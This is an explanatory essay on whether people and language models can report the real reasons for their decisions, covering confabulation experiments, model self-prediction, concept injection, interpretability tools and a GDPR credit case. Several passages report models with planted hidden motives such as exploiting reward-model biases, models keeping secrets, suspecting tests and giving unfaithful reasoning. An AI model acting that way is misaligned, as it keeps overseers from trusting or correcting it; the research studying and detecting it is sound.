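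In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered most of the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. Some of them were probably right, since 10 per cent would have given the expected answer without a cue. Like tests in which researchers plant hints in prompts, the experiment shows that the cues influenced the group's answers, but not which people they influenced.

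The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues could be more certain about single cases. In the 1970s they studied people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, and sees what is on the right. The researchers showed one patient a chicken's claw on his right and a snowy scene on his left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. But the speaking half of his brain had not seen the snow. Very few people have had this operation, so these cases show how convincing a false reason can sound, but not how often healthy people give one.

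In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 healthy people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice by something that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which can't have been why they chose the other face.

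Confabulation is giving a false account of one's own reasons while believing it is true, which distinguishes it from lying.

### What an outsider could have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people usually explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by consulting any memory of how they made it. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only be applying the general idea that people enjoy parties when they like the guests. A stranger could have given the same explanation, though it may well be true.

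Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea in an experiment. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence a rating. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

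| Rating | Readers' reports and the facts' real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where most people know what ought to count, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows people are aware of their reasons only if it is more accurate than one from an observer who has only a general description of the case.

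Each of these figures compares averages for only five facts, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Critics objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the same experiment found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also say that they largely chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they were bad at predicting which influences would matter. We therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life.

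### When people's reports are reliable

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that people can accurately report what they are attending to during a task or shortly afterwards, but are unreliable when a question requires information they never attended to. Someone multiplying 47 by 86 aloud can accurately say that she has reached 282, but a shopper who paid no attention to where the stockings lay has no memory of their position.

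The two sides of the dispute are closer than *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* suggests by treating it as typical of polarised views on introspection. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people to explain choices they had already made. They accept that their studies don't rule out accurate reports when a researcher interrupts people during a task and coaches them to pay attention to their thinking.

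Adam Morris and colleagues published more encouraging results in 2025, finding that people knew a good deal about how they had weighed their options. The researchers had people choose repeatedly between options that differed in several attributes, estimated from the choices how much weight each person gave each attribute, and compared these weights with what the person said.

The tasks may explain much of the difference from the earlier results. Morris's participants could see everything they had to compare, whereas the shoppers were influenced by something they would not have considered a reason. Likewise, a loan officer might accurately describe how he weighed an applicant's income against her debts but be unaware that her accent also influenced him.

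### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

A language model can also describe itself correctly without observing itself. In one experiment, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly stated whether its temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, was high or low. Other researchers repeated this with different requests, as Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) describe in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. Models that had written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, and models that had written a factual one generally reported a low temperature, whatever the actual setting. A different model could infer the same thing by reading the text. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)* also cites a finding that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict that of other models.

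The standard test for privileged access, or information about itself that an outsider lacks, is a version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers:

1. Record a model's answers to thousands of questions.
2. Train the model on these records to predict facts about its own answers.
3. Train another model on the same records to predict the same facts about the original model.
4. Test both on new kinds of questions. If the original model does better, it seems to be using information that isn't in the records.

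Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test on models that are now old. A typical question asked a model what the second character of its answer would be if it continued the text "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. More training examples hardly improved a model's predictions of the other model.

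Binder and colleagues suspect that a model makes these predictions by simulating itself. It would first work out internally that it would write "Fuji", then pick out the second letter. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. Simulating itself would give a model a kind of privileged access to what it would do, but not to why. Similarly, a person can find out whether a joke would make her laugh by imagining hearing it, without knowing what makes it funny.

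The self-trained models had no advantage in predicting whether a remark such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer, a question closer to their reasons. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) got a different result with hints. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether Qwen would change its answer to a multiple-choice question if the hint were removed, and what the new answer would be. Qwen's predictions were entirely right in 83.4 per cent of cases, compared with 58.1 per cent for Llama's. Without this training, Qwen's were entirely right in 8.9 per cent.

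A difference between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. In Li's experiment, the model had to predict what its answer would be without the hint, which it could work out by answering the question. But Qwen was also better than Llama at predicting only whether its answer would change, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues casts doubt on whether the advantage comes from self-observation. They trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate a given pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 100 matches the reference descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 and Qwen3-8B 70.3. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0, so a closely related model could explain Llama 3.1 8B as well as it could explain itself. Li and colleagues think the two Llama models did better because their activations are similar. *Language Models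 Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language (2025)* had already noted that a model's advantage over another model at predicting itself may come from inherent differences between the two, not from introspection.

Results from 2026 also conflict. *Would this change your answer?* found no advantage for self-trained models, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a small advantage for models' own explanations. That advantage appeared even in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write a chain of thought before they answer, so it can't have come from one.

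Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether models could predict their own responses without being trained to do so. The questions included which word would come fifth in a model's reply, and which side it would take in a moral dilemma after reasoning about it. Models generally predicted their own responses better than other models did. If there were no real advantage, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 48 such experiments. But a model might predict its fifth word by composing the start of the reply internally, which would give it no information about why it chose that word.

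### Inserting a concept into the activations

Another way to test a model's reports is to change its activations, so that the researcher knows what a correct report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models in four steps:

1. Record the model's activations when the prompt asks about a word such as "dust", and subtract the average for other words. The pattern that remains represents dust.
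2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. While the model answers, add the pattern to its activations.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions the word, and then names the right concept.

The last condition matters because a model that had already written "dust" could infer from its own text that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey injected concepts at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injected concept, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so the patterns weren't simply pushing it towards "yes".

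Claude failed in most trials. Given the pattern for "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Even its successful reports contained details that nobody could check. Given the pattern for "constellations", Claude described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in its processing. Lindsey warns that Claude may confabulate such details.

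In an experiment similar to the one with swapped photographs, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Claude's reply in a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its answer thus depended partly on its earlier activations and not just on the text of the conversation, though in this case they led it to say it had intended a word it had not chosen.

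*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness (2026)* traced how Google's open model Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Some components respond to a disturbance in the activations and suppress others that would produce the default answer "no". Largely separate components in later layers identify the concept. Before its final stages of training, the model reported detecting a concept about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. When the researchers removed the part of the finished model's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Training may have taught the model to deny states it could otherwise have reported.

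### Does it detect a thought, or only that something is odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that this kind of detection falls short of introspection. To count as introspection, they argued, a report must depend on something an observer couldn't work out from the input, and the model must represent its own state as a state, not merely react to it. A simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers exceed a limit could pass a detection test, but nobody would say it introspects.

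Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had done well in the original test, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when they could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and no manipulation, they couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart. The researchers could not run the experiment on Lindsey's Claude models, and they don't claim to have proved that models lack introspection.

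Telling a model that it is obsessed with something also changes its activations, so a report that something is odd isn't entirely wrong. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could observe its own states without knowing where they came from. Their experiment is stronger evidence against the claim that models recognise tampering than against the claim that they detect anything about themselves. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection (2026)* altered the activations at particular positions without changing the visible text. It identified components that influence whether the model reports a change, and others that influence which position it names. A general sense that something is odd would not be enough to name the position.

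Singh and colleagues also questioned a test in which models predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well as the models. When the researchers changed the labels so that they no longer corresponded to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to chance.

Aoki and colleagues designed a task that models couldn't solve from the text. The model had to write the same sentence 50 times, and after each attempt it received a score calculated from its activations. It was told to make the score as high as possible. The activations shifted over time, but they shifted similarly when the scores were random. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models. However, the task requires a model to control its activations, which may be harder than reporting them.

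For someone who wants to know why a model made a decision, the most worrying case is a state that affects the output but that the model can't report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front (2026)* describes one. The researchers injected a pattern representing pain, which changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable where its answer formed. They could train the model to name the state without error, but without that training, none of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than the comparison trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

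### Reporting preferences that nobody described

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can explain a decision than experiments that ask it to detect an inserted concept, such as dust. The method resembles the one Morris and colleagues used with people. The researchers trained a version of Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa, who was buying a washing machine. Each character had random preferences, set by weights on five attributes such as noise and price. The training examples showed which of two products each character would choose, but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

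| Training steps | Agreement between its choices and the intended preferences | Agreement between its stated preferences and its choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model could not have guessed its weights from common sense, the way Nisbett and Wilson think people explain themselves, because the weights were random. It also couldn't read its earlier choices, because they weren't in the same conversation. After 1,000 training steps it already chose well, but the numbers it gave when asked about its preferences had little to do with its choices. Accurate reports appeared later, although nobody had trained the model to give them.

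Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether the models' reports came from the same source as their choices. They compared 32 pairs of models in which both chose about equally well but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they measured how much each part of the network contributed to choosing and to reporting. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the models that reported accurately, but on layer 49 in those that did not. It may therefore be possible to identify a model that reports unreliably even when the correct report is unknown.

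This is the best evidence so far that a language model can report something like its reasons, but only in a very simple setting. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose well but not to report accurately. The reports also describe a character's general preferences, which the model may have stored as knowledge without observing itself make any decision. With five attributes and fixed weights, a reader can work out from such a report why the model preferred one washing machine to another, but most decisions by language models don't follow a formula like this.

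### Should AI have to explain itself better than people do?

If people often can't observe their own reasons, it may seem unfair to demand more of AI. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of opaque algorithms risk applying a double standard. People explain their decisions by citing beliefs, goals and reasons, not what their neurons did, and others usually accept this. Zerilli and colleagues argued that AI systems should have to give the same kind of explanation, but not a much more detailed one.

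The claim that human decisions are opaque has good support, although Morris's results suggest that people know more about their deliberate choices than Nisbett and Wilson thought. The claim that society accepts people's explanations at face value has less support. A court of appeal examines whether a judge's stated reasons support the verdict, and an employer accused of discrimination can't settle the matter by sincerely denying it. Stated reasons also give people a standard for judging later decisions. If a loan officer says he refused an applicant because of her debts, she has grounds to complain if he approves someone with larger debts and an otherwise identical file. A model's rationale is useful in this way only if someone holds the model, or the bank using it, to that rationale.

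Evidence that people confabulate could also be a reason to hold people, as well as models, to a higher standard. It doesn't make a model's unfaithful explanation any more useful to the applicant.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes justified, and that in areas such as automated transport, algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people. Several differences between the two might justify this. When a driver says he thought the road was clear, listeners can fill in a great deal because they see and think in much the same way, but they can fill in far less for a network that misread a road sign because of a few stickers. A bank may also use one model for every decision, so that a single fault affects all the applicants.

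The most practical difference between people and models is that a model can be tested. A bank can rerun its model with a different address in an applicant's file, but it can't make a loan officer reconsider her application as if he had never seen it. It is reasonable to ask a bank that uses a model to run this test, even though it couldn't run the same test on a loan officer.

A demand for a full account of the model's steps is harder to defend, because a short and accurate one may not exist. If the bank had to abandon its model for that reason, an officer would decide the applicant's case instead and might be influenced by her accent without knowing it. Whether the applicant would be better off depends on how often the officer and the model make mistakes and how easily she could get them corrected, and comparing the quality of their explanations doesn't settle that.

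## Reading the computation directly

Researchers can record every activation in a model whose weights they have, and they have built tools that make parts of this recording readable. Some of these tools show what information a model holds at a given moment, but explaining a decision also requires showing that the model used that information.

### Splitting activations into features

Most units in a network respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes the network harder to read. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have units, so each concept is a pattern across many units, and the patterns overlap.

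A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to pull the patterns apart. It works on the whole list of numbers that one layer holds for one token, which researchers also call an activation, and rewrites it as a sum:

activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that pattern in this activation. These features are inside the model, unlike the inputs that a feature attribution scores. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild activations accurately while using few features at once.

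Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has learned the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, but it also equals 5 times the third. The penalty is lower when only the third is used, so the autoencoder represents the activation with one active feature. Real autoencoders have tens of thousands of features or more.

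This training doesn't require features to mean anything to a person. Afterwards, a person or, often, another language model names each feature based on the texts where it is most active. The usual check on a name is whether it predicts where else the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a name can pass this check by describing something that tends to occur alongside what the feature does. Even a correct name doesn't show how the model used the feature in a particular case.

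### Tracing one answer

Attribution graphs add the connections between features for a single prompt. Anthropic's researchers used one to find the two paths by which Claude added 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with a simpler case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Claude might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The method has four steps:

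1. Train a replacement model in which 30 million features do the work of the units that process each token. The parts that move information between tokens stay as they were in the original.
2. Run the replacement on the prompt, and add corrections wherever its numbers differ from the original's. Nobody can interpret the corrections, but their size shows how much the features miss.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output, and discard the weak influences.
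4. Group features with related meanings by hand, and draw the connections between the groups.

The graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also showed a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Claude apparently used both routes.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers then tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had relied only on a memorised sentence, the swap should not have worked. This is good evidence about one answer, because it shows that a step inside the model affected it.

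The Dallas prompt is among the roughly one quarter of prompts for which the tracing gave satisfying insight. Even in such cases, Lindsey and colleagues say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic adds that some of the mechanisms found may be artifacts of the tools. Neither source gives a percentage for how much of the computation a graph explains. In March 2025, when these reports were published, a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. The graphs also don't show why the model drew on some earlier tokens and not others, so they can't explain a decision that depended on paying attention to one passage rather than another.

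Lindsey and colleagues suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. If so, a learned computation may have no summary that is both short and accurate, even with better tools.

Even a graph that works can complicate the obvious explanation. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a version of Claude that had learned a hidden aim of exploiting supposed biases in the reward models used in training, including a bias towards recipes containing chocolate. Asked in one word for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Stronger paths ran from ordinary recipe features, apparently because training had also built in a habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

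### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation can pass a test like the Texas swap. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network had two inputs, A and B, and two middle layers of three units each. They trained it to output 1 when exactly one of the inputs was 1.

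The researchers first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give all the right answers when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then found an average of 535.8 ways to read each circuit's units as logical steps such as "and" and "or", or about 45,500 readings in total. One reading might be "A or B, but not both", and another "A without B, or B without A". These two always give the same result but reach it by different steps.

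In the second search, the researchers started instead with two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network that might carry out their steps. They tested each place by changing its activations and checking whether the output changed as the procedure predicted, much as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas. Both procedures passed perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

As the networks' middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations the circuit search found rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation, and choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow them to one either.

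Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different, but they think someone would have to show why the problem disappears. It may at least shrink. A task with two yes-or-no inputs has only four cases, which rule out few explanations, and networks trained on several such tasks at once had fewer valid explanations than networks trained on one. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone.

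One response is that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. That standard is reasonable for an engineer repairing a fault, but less so when someone disputes a decision. Suppose two circuits in a bank's network would each have been enough to refuse an applicant, and one of them relied on her address. The bank could describe only the other circuit, and its description would pass every test without mentioning her address.

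### Turning activations into English

Features and graphs take training to read. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool whose output is ordinary prose, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in detail. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

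1. The first copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training compares the rebuilt activation with the original and adjusts both copies to bring the two closer together.

The researchers measure success by

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

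A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean, and a score of 1 is perfect. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could score well without readable English by developing a private code. In some early experiments, the text degenerated into nonsense while the score rose. The researchers therefore started by training the first copy on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and penalised it for drifting far from that style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the scores fell only slightly.

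In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that Claude had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to Claude's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

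The same description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as an example of details the tool invents. A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more reliable. False claims did not become rarer during training.

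Even so, the descriptions have helped researchers find real causes. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.

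The researchers also ran a test in which an AI agent had to uncover a hidden motive that they had deliberately given a model. The model had the same aim as the one that put chocolate in soup. Without access to the model's training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, according to Anthropic, while agents without one succeeded in under 3 per cent, even when they had other tools. The autoencoder's descriptions helped agents connect the model's odd habits to a single motive, but did not help them find significantly more of those habits.

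### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argued in October 2026 that the rebuilding score measures the wrong thing, because the second copy can rebuild an activation from information that identifies it, without any information about what it does.

A description of an activation might have two parts: that it occurs around words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The description is scored by how well the activation can be rebuilt from it, so if the first part is enough to rebuild it, deleting the second doesn't change the score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words change the rebuilt activation. Researchers could distinguish the true claim from the false one by altering the activation and observing the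 model's output.

Some of Anthropic's results seem to count against this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But all of these claims were about the text the model was reading, not what the model was doing with it. False claims close to the topic also helped more than unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right activation rather than truth.

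In another experiment, researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but its system prompt implied that even numbers earned a reward. Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one activation and pushed Claude's activations in the corresponding direction. Claude gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the answer, but they doubt this proves the activation was a belief about rewards, since a representation of the prompt's instructions could have responded in the same way.

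The argument is a sound objection to the score, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are usually wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked each case study by another method. The more serious worry is that such checks are hardest to make where people most want to use the tool. For example, descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations. These signs of suspicion tended to become rarer when researchers made test prompts more realistic. But the same would have happened if the activations had reflected only the prompts' artificial style, and nobody can check directly what Claude believed.

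### An error caused by two names

Prompts are much easier to check than beliefs, because a researcher can change a prompt and run the model again. In August 2026 Adam Karvonen and colleagues used this in *Would this change your answer?* to test whether tools that read activations help to explain ordinary behaviour. They judged an explanation by whether it helped someone predict the model's responses to altered prompts. For this they needed thousands of behaviours with tested causes, which they collected with an automated procedure called CHIVE:

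1. A model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. An AI investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in various ways, runs the model again each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

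One prompt asked Google's model Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function takes a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by max, rounds down, and adds min. With max = 10 and min = 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range, for instance as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

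Further edits narrowed down the cause.

| Prompt | Responses with the error (approx.) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the program | 93% |

Gemma evidently read the two names together as the limits of a range, even though its step-by-step account of the arithmetic was correct. The rest of the program contributed little to the error. This is a much better explanation than most in the literature on single decisions, and investigations like it cost one or two dollars each. But it only traces the error to the input. It doesn't show how the names overrode the arithmetic inside the network, or what in the training data made them so influential.

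The method also revealed that a model, like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers choosing stockings, was influenced by an option's position but gave a different reason for its choice. When asked to choose two television programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its chain of thought cited the programme's popularity. But the programme was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

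### Three tools that did not help

The researchers turned these experiments into claims for a predictor to judge true or false. Each claim was that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. They left out edits with effects in between, because chance variation could have determined the answer. For example, renaming both parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit was true. The false claims were also plausible, because they came from edits that the investigator had thought worth trying.

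A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools on the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

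| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools clearly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and for the full set of 4,433 claims about Gemma, before the researchers removed those with vague or confusing causes. Giving the predictor more opportunities to use the tools made no difference.

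The tools did affect the predictor's verdicts. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its verdict on 16 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, mostly to say that the edit would have no effect. This made it less accurate on the true claims and more accurate on the false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

A description can be on topic and still mislead. When a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which nobody had mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the researchers changed the default, the behaviour disappeared. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. Given these descriptions, Opus wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter, although without them it had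 noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and got the answer right.

The researchers searched the natural language autoencoder's output for statements that the edited part of the prompt had caused the behaviour. They found one for 3 of the 479 true claims they examined, or 0.6 per cent. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the predictor had to guess that they were connected. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, but it doesn't show why the link was missing. Single activations may not contain it, or they may contain it in a form that current tools don't extract.

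The same data were more useful for training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to judge claims about their own behaviour. Both improved on new claims and on questions with planted hints, which their training had not included. In one hint test, users gave an opinion about who was to blame in a dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards it said this in 82 per cent of the cases where removing the opinion did change the verdict and 9 per cent of those where it didn't.

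But on the new claims, the trained models did about as well as Opus, which had only read the conversations. They also showed no sign of privileged access to themselves. After the same training, Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen3-8B as well as Qwen predicted itself, and vice versa. The models had apparently learned how they tend to behave, which an attentive outsider could also learn.

### Planted quirks and ordinary behaviour

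All three tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide something and an investigator had to find it. They probably helped there because the investigator could look for concepts that didn't belong. A model that has learned to keep a word secret, for example, may have that word active in its network when nothing in the prompt suggests it. A mention of reward models in a conversation about recipes stands out in the same way. In the randomNum case, however, the cause was two words in the prompt, "max" and "min". The investigator could already see them, and detecting them in the network doesn't show her whether they affected the model's decision.

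Tools might still help by suggesting causes that nobody would have thought of, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this happens often. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours that natural language autoencoders had helped to diagnose, including the replies in Russian, without giving the causes. For each behaviour, both models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts, though someone would still have to find out which guess was right.

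The study's negative result has limits. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing activations or editing the prompt would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. This ruled out the kind of test that confirmed the role of Texas. The study also did not try attribution graphs, which are designed to show influence. Some effects may be impossible to foresee without trying the edit, so nobody knows how high the best possible predictor could have scored.

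The researchers also chose behaviours that anyone with access to the model can explain by editing the prompt, without a tool. Tools would be more valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Failure on the easier questions suggests that tools will also fail on the harder ones, but doesn't prove it, because a suspicion that the prompt doesn't mention might stand out the way a planted quirk does.

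Activations did reveal more than the text on a narrower question, whether a chain of thought is faithful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tracked which words a model's activations favoured, layer by layer, as it wrote out its reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to detect unfaithful chains of thought. Across five datasets it averaged about 75 per cent accuracy with a Qwen model, where guessing would get 50, while a language model that judged only the text averaged about 58. A reader warned that a chain of thought is unfaithful knows not to rely on it, but still doesn't know the real reason for the answer.

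## What can be asked of those who must account for a decision

A bank that can't explain a refusal completely and faithfully still has to tell the applicant something. Courts and lawmakers have had to decide what it must say. The fullest European answer is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began with a phone contract for €10 a month.

### A score that didn't match the refusal

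An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, so the authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it.

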